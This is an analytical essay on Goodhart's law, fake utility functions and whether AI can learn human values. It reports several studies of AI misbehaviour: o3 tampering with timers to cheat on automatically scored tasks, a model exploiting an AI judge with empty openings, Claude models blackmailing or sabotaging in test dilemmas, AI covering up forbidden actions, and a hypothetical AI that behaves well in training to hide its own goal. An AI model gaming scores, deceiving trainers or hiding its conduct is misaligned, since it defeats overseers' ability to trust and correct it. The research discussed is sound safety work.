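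A designer might also rule out spikes by assuming that neither humans nor the agent would value two almost identical states very differently. An agent that was badly wrong about one state would then also be wrong about neighbouring states, and a strict enough test would catch it. But in a world with many dimensions the test would have to be extraordinarily strict, because a region a tenth as wide as the world in each of 20 dimensions fills only one part in 10^20 of it.

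Cross and colleagues admit that the agent in their proof isn't very natural, and that they show only that catastrophic agents exist, not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate how likely that is, we would need to know which values training tends to produce. There is some evidence that training favours simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

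### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

In their third model, a response to Neth, human value depends on a finite list of attributes and rises with each one. The training guarantees that the agent's values also depend on all of these attributes and rise with each one, but the agent may trade them off differently. The researchers call this a *tradeoff proxy*.

Such an agent always aims for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of possible outcomes at which no attribute can rise unless another falls. From anywhere else, it could get more of something it values without giving anything up. By the theorem, if the set of possible outcomes is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when humans value some point on the frontier at η or less. The harder half of the proof shows that any point on the frontier, however lopsided, is the favourite of some agent that cares about every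 attribute. It constructs values for which a curve of equally good outcomes touches the set of possible outcomes only at that point.

Such an agent would choose 14.995 units of friendship, 14.995 of knowledge and 0.01 of variety if its utility function weighted the logarithms of the three goods in those proportions. The agent does value variety, but hardly ever enough to give up friendship or knowledge for it.

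In the researchers' example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Some agents with these values would buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many awful meals as possible. But none would close the restaurant, because then there would be no meals and no satisfied customers. A tradeoff proxy can bring about the worst outcome only if that outcome is on the frontier, which the researchers consider possible but not very natural.

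So a complete list gives some protection, but less than one might hope. How much depends on how bad the outcomes are at the ends of the frontier, and on how far the agent's weights are from ours, since small errors in the weights caused very little loss in the earlier table.

### Rare but very large errors

The first section used a simple model in which a score M equals the true value G plus an error. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang analyse this model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and distinguish three ways choosing the highest scores can fail. Under *weak* Goodhart, a higher score eventually stops indicating a higher true value, so further selection is useless but harmless. Under *strong* Goodhart, further selection does harm. Under *infinite* Goodhart, the expected true value falls without limit.

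Strong Goodhart can occur when the true value has a limited range and the errors follow a *power law*, under which enormous errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. A mediocre candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it, so the mediocre candidates who pass tend to score higher than the good ones. As the threshold rises, the average true value of those who pass first improves and then falls back to what a random choice would give.

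The researchers draw a rough rule from this. If the correlation between score and true value is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive when the errors are of this kind. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe selection is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of anything people care about come close to that.

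They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The test greatly underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test score had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539.

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, but it isn't when a list leaves something out. In the three-goods example, the error (the proxy minus the true value) is −ln z, which grows without limit as variety disappears, so it is largest where the outcome is worst. This is closer to infinite Goodhart, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain by making the errors most erratic for the worst outcomes.

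### Stopping early

If a proxy is useful at first and harmful later, an obvious remedy is to stop optimising it in between. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often proxies follow this pattern in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. In each world they gave a program a proxy reward that differed from the true reward, and recorded both as the program optimised the proxy harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks, but it shows that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always end badly.

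Their explanation is geometric. They represent each way of behaving as a point in a many-sided solid, positioned by how often it leads to each action in each situation. The proxy reward and the true reward each increase in some direction. If the angle between those directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, at least until the program reaches a face of the solid. The program then moves along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

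The geometry also gives a safe point for the program to stop. Suppose we know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. While the program moves at an angle of less than 90° − θ to the proxy's direction, every possible true reward rises. Beyond that angle, at least one of them falls. The program can detect this without knowing the true reward, because the proxy reward then rises at less than sin θ times its maximum possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the program should stop when the proxy reward rises at less than half that rate.

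In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the program stops as soon as any one candidate for the true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise. The rule also needs a correct limit on θ. Designers who have forgotten a value are likely to think their proxy is more accurate than it is, and if they set the limit too low, the rule no longer guarantees that true reward won't fall.

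### Choosing from the better options

Cross and colleagues suggest another remedy, the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the available actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose there are a million actions and the proxy mistakenly ranks a disastrous one first. A maximiser is certain to choose it. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks from the top 10,000, so it has one chance in 10,000 of choosing the disaster. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given action as it would be if it picked at random from all of them.

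The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. If one ordinary plan in a hundred is a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% might choose only disastrous plans. The risk also adds up over many decisions. If each of 10,000 decisions has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

The three goods show how hard it can be to choose q. Suppose the agent considers every division of the budget equally, ranks them by ln x + ln y, and picks at random from the top:

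| The agent picks from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| all divisions | 5.7 |
| the top half | 6.1 |
| the top tenth | 5.4 |
| the top hundredth | 4.0 |
| the single best | no lower limit |

Choosing from the top half is slightly better than choosing at random, but choosing from the top tenth is slightly worse. An agent with the right values would get 6.91. So the quantilizer avoids the worst outcome but gives up much of the benefit that made a powerful agent attractive, and its designers can't tell from the proxy that the top half is a better choice than the top hundredth. An agent that limits how hard it optimizes may also lose to a rival that doesn't.

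### A list with one entry

A list that contains only intelligence leaves out far more than variety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers this case, in which the list has one value (J = 1). More intelligence requires more computing, which uses matter and energy that people also need, so intelligence competes with the other goods. Whether the result is a disaster depends on whether more intelligence can make up for having no friendship, play or happiness at all. People who think it can will lose nothing by their own standards, but most people presumably think it can't.

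Limiting the optimisation would help, but the agent could then do very little. William Frankena's full list, shortened in the first section, has eighteen groups of values. Suppose they all matter equally and point at right angles to one another. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, a proxy that contains only one of them is 76 degrees away from the true direction. To be safe, the agent would have to stop as soon as its rate of progress fell below 97% of the maximum possible, which could happen almost as soon as it met an obstacle.

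Giving even a little weight to another value could make a surprisingly large difference. Suppose a machine that controls all the Sun's light values intelligence and human welfare, with a billionth of the weight on welfare. If both values have the logarithmic form used above, the machine will leave people a billionth of the light, which is about twice what the Earth receives now. If each unit of light instead has a fixed value, which is higher when the machine uses the light for intelligence, it will leave people nothing.

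## Values learned from people instead of written down

In 2007, people who proposed a goal for an AI usually imagined a programmer writing it down, so the AI would lack any value the programmer forgot. Developers now train language models first to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then to give answers that people rate highly. Nobody has to remember to mention boredom, because the training text already includes people's complaints about it. If models can learn values this way, the worry about fake utility functions might seem out of date.

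### Asking a model what is good

People often used stories to explain the old worry. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone wishes for their mother to be farther from a burning building, and the wish comes true when an explosion throws her out of it. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used another story in a 2017 talk. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. If the broom gets a score of 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 when it isn't, each extra bucket makes it slightly surer that the cauldron is full, however sure it already was, and the score doesn't drop when the floor gets wet.

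GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, usually does what people mean, not just what they literally ask for. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI more optimistic. He was writing about what MIRI called the *value identification problem*, the problem of specifying a function that rates outcomes about as people would.

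An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 does answer when asked, and Barnett thinks it can "transparently pinpoint to us which outcomes are good and which outcomes are bad" nearly as well as an average person. He offered to bet that models would soon be about as reliable as people. A program could then consult the model whenever it needed to rate an outcome. Barnett does not argue that GPT-4 "actually cares about maximizing human value."

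According to Barnett, MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify the function and to get an AI to care about maximising it. Soares's talk supports this reading, since he divided most of "the critical work" into finding a good way for an AI to learn values and making sure that it pursues what it has learned. If the first part has turned out to be fairly easy, the complexity of value shows that an AI must learn human values, but not that learning them will be hard.

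### Understanding and wanting

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". Getting something into an AI's preferences, he wrote, "is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and he and MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Nobody has a reliable way to give an AI any particular goal, and an unreliable method is more likely to go wrong if the goal is complicated. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well use them, though a lack of good bearings was never the obstacle to building one.

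Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he does say this several times in his post. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 so early. He also thought MIRI "should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment", which means getting an AI to adopt the goal its designers intended.

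They still disagree about whether a good judge makes it much easier to give an AI good goals. Barnett accepted one participant's summary that human values once seemed to need a very long description, but now a short program can tell an AI to ask GPT what is good. A critic replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which nobody thinks would help much. Another participant found this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and have access to everything it was considering. That reply handles speed and context well, but it still assumes that the rest of the AI will act on the model's advice.

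A defender of MIRI's view argued that it is harder to train an AI to want the right things than to understand the world, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has bad preferences. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will fail at many tasks, but one that is indifferent to people may be just as good at all of them. An opponent pointed out that trainers can give a low score to anything they dislike. The defender then imagined an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and believes it will get to do so if it pleases its trainers. It would behave as well in training as an AI that cared about people, so the trainers could not use scores to tell them apart.

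Another participant added that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier for training to pick out, including bad ones. Progress in language models doesn't settle the more important question of whether human values become easier to pick out relative to the alternatives.

Barnett seems to be right that models now do something MIRI had described as difficult, but Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't show what a model will pursue. Barnett is unsure how hard it is to make an AI care, and sees little strong evidence either way.

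### Answers that fool the judge

"Bring about whatever this model rates highest" is itself a one-line utility function, so we can test it like the others by looking for its maximum. The model's ratings may be right in every case that people have checked, but a powerful search will also cover cases nobody has checked, and the highest rating it finds may be wrong.

For years, developers have trained language models using people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model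 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the true score closely followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the formula gives:

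| Answers to choose from | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 0.38 |

Choosing from 150 answers gives a better result than choosing from a million, even though the reward model would score the choice from a million higher. Larger reward models and more training data reduced this problem. The experiment has an obvious weakness, since it measured true quality with another network instead of human judgments, and all the models were small by today's standards.

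More capable judges have failed in similar ways. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model with 72 billion parameters graded another model's answers to reasoning problems. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the other model stopped solving the problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge often marked as correct. Several leading models made the same mistake when used as judges, sometimes for an answer that was just a colon. The researchers mostly fixed the problem by training a judge on thousands of empty answers labelled as wrong. Designers can therefore repair a flaw like this once they find it, but the researchers found this one because the answers were absurd. They might not have noticed wrong answers that also looked right to people.

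In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of research engineering tasks with automatic scoring. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, for example by tampering with the timer instead of making a program faster. On another set of tasks, where it generally couldn't see how the scoring worked, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. When METR described the cheating to o3 and asked ten times whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. As Barnett would expect, the model could judge the outcome correctly when asked, but that judgement had not stopped it from cheating, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's concern.

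Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no amount of care will remove such failures completely. They divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three errors, none of which can be negative:

- Approximation error: no network of limited size can represent every function.
- Estimation error: the training examples are only a sample of what the model will meet. A program that learned to recognise insects from photographs may fail when there are no leaves in the background.
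- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds the best settings.

In practice, all three would be above zero even if designers specified the goal perfectly. Maier and colleagues add that designers never specify it perfectly, and that nobody can predict how much optimisation will turn the remaining gap into a disaster. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

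The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, but the conclusion needs more support, because the theorems in the last section allow for harmless gaps as well as disastrous ones. Maier and colleagues think disastrous gaps are plausibly the default, since nobody has shown that real errors are harmless. That justifies caution, but it doesn't establish how likely disastrous gaps are.

### Do trained values carry over?

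If training only teaches a model how to behave in the situations its trainers thought of, learned values have the same problem as a written list. The best evidence on this comes from experiments on Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas that give a model a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

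The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then had Claude write examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

Another dataset did equally well with 1/28 as much text. In it, the AI gives thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas but never faces one itself. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When trained on the advice without this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

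These results suggest that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts. Practice at advising users on matters such as copyright disputes improved its behaviour in a very different situation, where it had to decide whether to blackmail an engineer. The results also show that success on a narrow test can be misleading. Anthropic had trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

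The character a model plays also affects how it behaves. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think it then relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which included a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found that improvements can carry over to new settings. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress only because people had already noticed these faults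 and built tests for them, which no one can do for a value that everyone has overlooked.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Such behaviour is also getting harder to catch. People can often tell that a model is planning something bad by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to look for bad intentions in the network itself, which might eventually distinguish the AI that cares about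 people from the one whose goal is to calculate pi.

These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that well-chosen training can carry over to a different kind of situation, while Lindsey describes how often it fails to. Neither finding shows what a model would do if it were too powerful for anyone to correct.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, shares Barnett's optimism about present models and much of Yudkowsky's fear. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. He thinks it would be a close call to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each want after ideal reflection, and says he would probably choose Claude.

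### How language models weigh humans and animals

A model that learns values from people may also learn the stand-ins they use for what they care about. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave seven language models from 2024 and 2025 several tests that psychologists had used on people. In one test, a human and a chimpanzee are dying, and there is medicine for only one of them. The models are told how mentally capable each patient is and that both can suffer equally.

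People favoured the human over the chimpanzee in every version. When the two were equally capable, all seven models answered that it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two favoured neither. When the human was more capable, six favoured the human. Nearly all the models also favoured the more capable of two humans, whereas people favoured that person only slightly.

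So these models seem to use intelligence as a measure of how much a being matters, much as the LessWrong commenter did in 2012. They can't be using it as a proxy for the capacity to suffer, because both patients in the question have the same capacity. They may be using it as a proxy for a longer or richer future, or the wording may have led them to it. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that only mental capacity and species varied, and that a model might give weight to something irrelevant if the question drew attention to it. A useful check would be to describe one patient as taller and see whether that changes the models' answers.

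In other tests, however, the models chose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs on sinking boats, and were told nothing about their abilities. They nearly always saved one human, even if 100 animals would drown. They did this more consistently than human adults, and far more than children. The models may have assumed that humans are more capable, in which case "human" was a proxy for intelligence. But greater intelligence doesn't obviously make one person worth more than 100 pigs, so this explanation also needs an assumption about how steeply value rises with intelligence.

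The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but continued in a neutral or approving way 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens. This difference follows the eating habits of Western countries, which would have appeared throughout the models' training text. Neither species nor intelligence explains it, since pigs and dogs are both nonhuman and probably about equally intelligent.

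The models could also recognize speciesism. A larger group of 17 models was given 1,003 remarks that treated animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. They labeled 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They labeled remarks about fur wrong more often (49%) than remarks about meat (28%), as many people do. Newer and more capable models did not consistently label more remarks wrong.

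If the goal is a judge that agrees with people, the models succeeded on meat and fur but not on medicine, where they put much more weight on intelligence than people did. Barnett's standard was a judge about as good as a human, and a judge can meet that standard on average while still differing from people in a consistent direction. A hospital that let such a judge allocate scarce medicine might put patients with intellectual disabilities last every time, even though most people would choose almost at random between them and other patients.

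The tests included no AI systems. A model that applied the same rule to them would save a sufficiently capable AI before any human. The experiment didn't test whether the model would still do so if the AI felt nothing, because both patients could suffer.

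## How charitably to read an incomplete account of value

Few people who say they value intelligence would want a hospital to always put patients with intellectual disabilities last. Taking such statements literally, as in earlier sections, shows what they imply, but it might seem unfair to someone who meant to name only one of many things they care about. In 2013, readers of Lukas Gloor's *Arguments Against Speciesism* debated how much of a speaker's unstated view a critic should fill in.

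### The exchange under Gloor's essay

One reader objected that no short, reasonable-looking list of ethical criteria will capture the complexity of value. The reader called this the "standard argument" and called such lists fake utility functions. Gloor replied that his own utility function felt real to him, and that someone could have many terminal values and still care about animals.

Charlie Steiner, who then posted as Manfred and now writes about how machines could learn human values, commented that Gloor should answer better arguments than the idea that species are timeless essences. Steiner withdrew part of the complaint after realising that the post argued against only one criterion, species, but kept the rest. Steiner wrote that it isn't enough to avoid deliberately misrepresenting the other side and that "you have to actively steelman", which means restating a position in its strongest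 form before judging it.

Gloor's list collected the features other people cite to explain why it is wrong to torture a human. It wasn't an account of his own values, and he said he wasn't defending any particular ethical framework, so the list wasn't a fake utility function. His conclusion, that the same suffering is equally bad whoever feels it, concerns only one part of a utility function. Someone who accepts it can still value friendship, knowledge and anything else, in as complicated a way as they like.

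A reader could still ask why the part about suffering should be simple when the rest isn't. In the same comments, the philosopher David Pearce was quoted as saying that beings of equal sentience deserve equal care, other things being equal. Someone replied that this might mean almost nothing, because humans and animals differ in so many other ways, including what they contribute to society, what they have agreed to, and species itself. A claim of equality has content only if it specifies which of these can differ without changing what a being deserves. Gloor's claim allows all of them to differ as long as the suffering is the same, so it has content and could be false.

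Gloor's list is incomplete because it covers only the victim's features. One reader pointed out that the torturer's features matter too. This reader would be horrified to find a child torturing a mouse, but would respond differently to a cat doing it. Gloor could add this to his account without changing anything else, because the mouse suffers just as much in both cases.

### Is "too simple" an objection?

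In the LessWrong debate about potential friends, the proposer said that looking for general laws is a bad method in ethics, and the critic answered that complexity is a reason to doubt every theory. A third participant objected that it is a stronger reason to doubt some theories than others. If we are sure that value is complex, a simple theory is certainly wrong, while a complicated one is only probably wrong. The reply was that this rules out a simple theory as the finished account, but not as a first approximation.

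Ruling out the simple theory also raises the probability of any particular rival very little. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to one simple theory and divides the other 80% equally among a thousand complicated ones, so that each gets 0.08%. If they then learn that value is complex and drop the simple theory, each of the others rises to 0.1%.

A theory that is certainly false can still be the best guide available. If we use least squares to fit a curve with *k* adjustable numbers to *n* noisy measurements, the curve's average squared error at the measured points is the error of the best possible curve of that type plus *kσ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. With ten measurements and a variance of 1, noise adds 0.2 to the error of a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers. It adds 1 to the error of a curve with ten adjustable numbers, which can pass through every point.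 The straight line is therefore more accurate unless the true relationship bends enough to add more than 0.8 to the line's error. If moral intuitions are like noisy measurements, someone who adds a clause to their theory for every intuition will fit the mistaken ones too.

The defender of complicated conditions rejected this comparison with science, because nobody can run a moral experiment and, in the defender's view, our moral values come from gut reactions in the first place. If an explanation of those reactions has bad implications, that counts against the explanation. On this view, none of the reactions are noise, so the theory with the most clauses fits best. But hardly anyone trusts all their reactions. A man who recoils from a disfigured stranger will usually decide that his reaction was wrong, not that the stranger matters less.

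Gloor had set aside empathy and social stability because he thought a theory of ethics should look at each relevant factor in isolation. He argued that if babies didn't matter in themselves, a society could farm them whenever its people were happy to. A reader replied that without air a feather would fall as fast as a rock, but nobody ignores the air when designing a parachute. Engineers still need the simple law of falling bodies, and they learn it before they learn to correct for air. But it would be dangerous to build a parachute using the uncorrected law, just as it would be dangerous to give a powerful machine a first approximation of human values as its goal.

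### Which exclusions can someone add?

If nobody can state all their values, a person who has lost an argument can always say that they also value something else. Steiner had suggested that moral weight might decline gradually with distance from humans. Gloor accepted that this was consistent, but asked why anyone should bother with ethical argument if they were going to be so arbitrary. Someone answered, "Yes, value is complex. So what? The utility function is not up for grabs." That last sentence is a LessWrong slogan meaning that people can use reason to work out how to get what they value, but not what to value, and a racist could use it too.

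In *Arguments Against Speciesism*, Gloor claims that any reasoning used to reject his conclusion could also justify racism or sexism, or would permit torturing babies in some imaginable case. The reader mentioned earlier who wanted moral judgements to rest on evidence made a similar claim. An opponent replied that if we don't insist on square pizzas, someone could order one that is half an inch wide and twenty feet long, but that is no reason to order only square ones. Likewise, accepting some values without evidence doesn't commit anyone to accepting all of them.

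The pizza argument shows that a person can favour humans and reject racism without contradicting themselves, but it gives them no answer to an equally consistent racist. Another reader's defence of sympathy has the same limitation. In response to Gloor's point about genocide by killers who feel no sympathy, the reader proposed a permanent list of the beings we sympathise with now. The victims would then still matter by our standard, even if we lost all sympathy for them tomorrow. But the killers could make a permanent list of their own that leaves out their victims.

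Another proposal, from the critic in the debate about potential friends, was to assume that a being matters unless it lacks something that is clearly and generally required. Rocks fail this test because they have no experiences, so they can't suffer or want anything. Low intelligence doesn't justify excluding anyone, because children can be unintelligent and still deserve to be treated well. The critic wanted most of the burden of proof to fall on people who would exclude more beings from moral concern.

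Critics of Gloor doubted that such a circle would ever stop growing. One asked what prevents us from calling it pain when an amoeba draws back from a probe. Another warned that enough cockroaches or bacteria would eventually outweigh humanity. Even if bacteria are very unlikely to feel anything, they may still outweigh us, because Earth has roughly 10^30 of them. If there is a one in a billion chance that they matter, and each would then count for a billionth of a person, their expected weight is that of a trillion people. The proposal is a good reason not to exclude a being carelessly, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give remote possibilities.

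*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends a more modest claim, that being human can matter morally along with other things. Its author finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing" and isn't looking for an excuse to let animals suffer. The claim is a partial specification, meaning that it states some of what matters and leaves out the rest, so it would be a mistake to attack it for being incomplete. But a modest claim can still be wrong. Someone could say just as modestly that being white matters along with other things, so the defender still has to explain why being human is morally relevant and being white isn't.

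### Wei Dai on simple values

So far, both sides have assumed that human values are complex. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an early form of digital money, doubts that this tells us as much as people think. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), he accepts that we have many values that don't reduce to one another. But he argues that only a few of them may shape the distant future, because most of our wants may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy.

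Suppose a person has eleven values. Ten of them can each be fully satisfied with the resources of one star, while the eleventh, pleasure, increases in proportion to resources. If this person controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, they would use ten stars for the first ten values and the rest for pleasure. Dai's own example is an alien who has ordinary human values and an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with orgasmium, but who is hard to tell apart from anyone else as long as he can't do it.

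Dai thought designers might therefore get us nearly everything we want by building an AI with only the few values that scale, which they could perhaps write down by hand. In the example, if each star devoted to any value is worth 1, leaving out the other ten values loses only 10 out of 100 billion. Dai pointed out that this works only if the values add together, because if pleasure is worthless without friendship, leaving out friendship loses everything.

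More computers can always solve more problems, so a person who values intelligence could always want more of it. Even if they sincerely list a dozen other values, they might still want most of the galaxy turned into computers, unless they think some amount of intelligence is enough.

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, Dai questioned the complexity of value. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution left us with a thousand separate desires, but Dai saw no reason to think that all of them are values. The brain also contains whatever makes some people addicted to gambling, and few would want to preserve that. Another participant asked whether Dai would give up boredom, or sympathy for other people. Dai thought he might. He sometimes wished he were less easily bored, and he suspected that a future without boredom seemed bad to him only because he wanted to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. He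 concluded that people have to create their values out of their feelings, and need a reason to include each feeling, not just to leave one out.

One participant replied that brains hold an enormous amount of information and very few possible goals are simple, so expecting a simple goal to emerge would be like expecting the air in a room to collect in one corner and form a regular grid. This is a good argument about goals picked at random, but Dai was talking about what people would choose after reflection, which may simplify their goals. The history of ethics suggests that reflection can lead to one basic value or to several. Sidgwick concluded after years of thought that only happiness is good in itself, while W. D. Ross, who thought just as carefully, ended up with a list of several goods.

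The participant who had asked about boredom tried a different argument, about an AI that makes a cheeseburger on request. It must not burn down the world or kill the neighbour's dog for meat, so it seems to need to know a lot about what people care about. Dai suggested a short rule that gives a negative score to anything consequential that leaves a certain area, except a cheeseburger. But the AI would still have to judge what counts as "consequential". Heat, sound and the smell of frying will all leave the area, and it needs some way to know that these are acceptable and poisonous smoke isn't. Dai is more convincing on the general point that there are so many simple goals that our failure to think of a good one is only weak evidence that none exists.

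He concluded that defenders of complexity might only be able to say that the plans of people with simple values are bad by the defenders' own standards. This weakens the general claim that anyone who professes a simple value is mistaken about themselves. It doesn't affect the better-strategy test, in which each person judges the outcome by their own standards. But even if our values turn out to be simple, nobody can write them into a machine until we know what they are.

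### If there are no true values to miss

A participant in the 2011 discussion pointed out that Dai might begin his reflection by relaxing his resistance to simple values, while the participant would begin by strengthening theirs, and that the two could end up with very different values. If so, it isn't clear which values a short account of either person should match.

Steiner makes this objection more general in a series of essays on Goodhart's law. Steiner says that people have no true values "written in Fortran", an old programming language, inside their skulls, although the law is usually described as a gap between a proxy and some true value. To work out someone's values, we have to decide which atoms belong to that person and what to do when that person says different things at different times. Different choices give different answers, none of which was already stored in the brain.

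A 2018 mathematical result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann supports part of this. They treated a person's behaviour as the result of what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. We can't separate the two by observing behaviour alone. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. We also need assumptions about what people are like.

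This is a serious problem for the theorems about lists of values, which begin with a function that describes what humans want, but it is less serious for the idea of a fake utility function. Suppose we make reasonable assumptions and find that four accounts of a person's values fit their behaviour equally well. In the earlier example, in which an agent divides 30 units among friendship, knowledge and variety, these could be the sum of the logarithms, the same sum with ln(1 + z) for variety, the product xyz, and the plain total. Going from an equal division to one with almost no variety is worse on the first three accounts and makes no difference on the fourth. So we can say the change was a mistake without knowing which account is true, or whether any of them is, but we can't say how much the agent lost.

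Values that shift under persuasion are harder to deal with. A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* imagined a weak but hostile AI that posts a story online. The story inspires a reader to adopt values that lead them to help the AI. If a person's values are whatever their thinking leads to, it is hard to explain what went wrong.

The reply offered two tests. The first is whether the story deceived the reader, either with false statements or by showing only one unlikely possibility. The second is whether the reader would have reached similar values after hearing other arguments. If nearly all the people the reader might have become would find these new values alien, the AI has exploited a quirk in how the reader thinks. This test relies on Yudkowsky's idea of *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, as far as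 those wishes agree. The first participant asked what would happen if those wishes didn't agree, and the answer was that we might have to stop describing past changes in morality as progress.

### A fair version of "I value intelligence"

In the 2016 debate on Econlib, Huemer described the graph that Caplan would need to justify his views about animals. A being's interests would count for almost nothing up to the intelligence of a cow, then for much more near human intelligence, and then the line would flatten out. If it didn't flatten, Einstein's interests would be vastly more important than ours, and it would be permissible for very intelligent aliens to torture us for a little amusement. Huemer thought the most anyone could say for this view was that it didn't contradict itself. Caplan replied that the graph described his view accurately.

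The table uses invented scores to compare this kind of curve with weights proportional to intelligence. On the curve, a score of *q* has a weight of 1/(1 + e^((50 − q)/5)).

| Being | Score | Proportional weight | Weight on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
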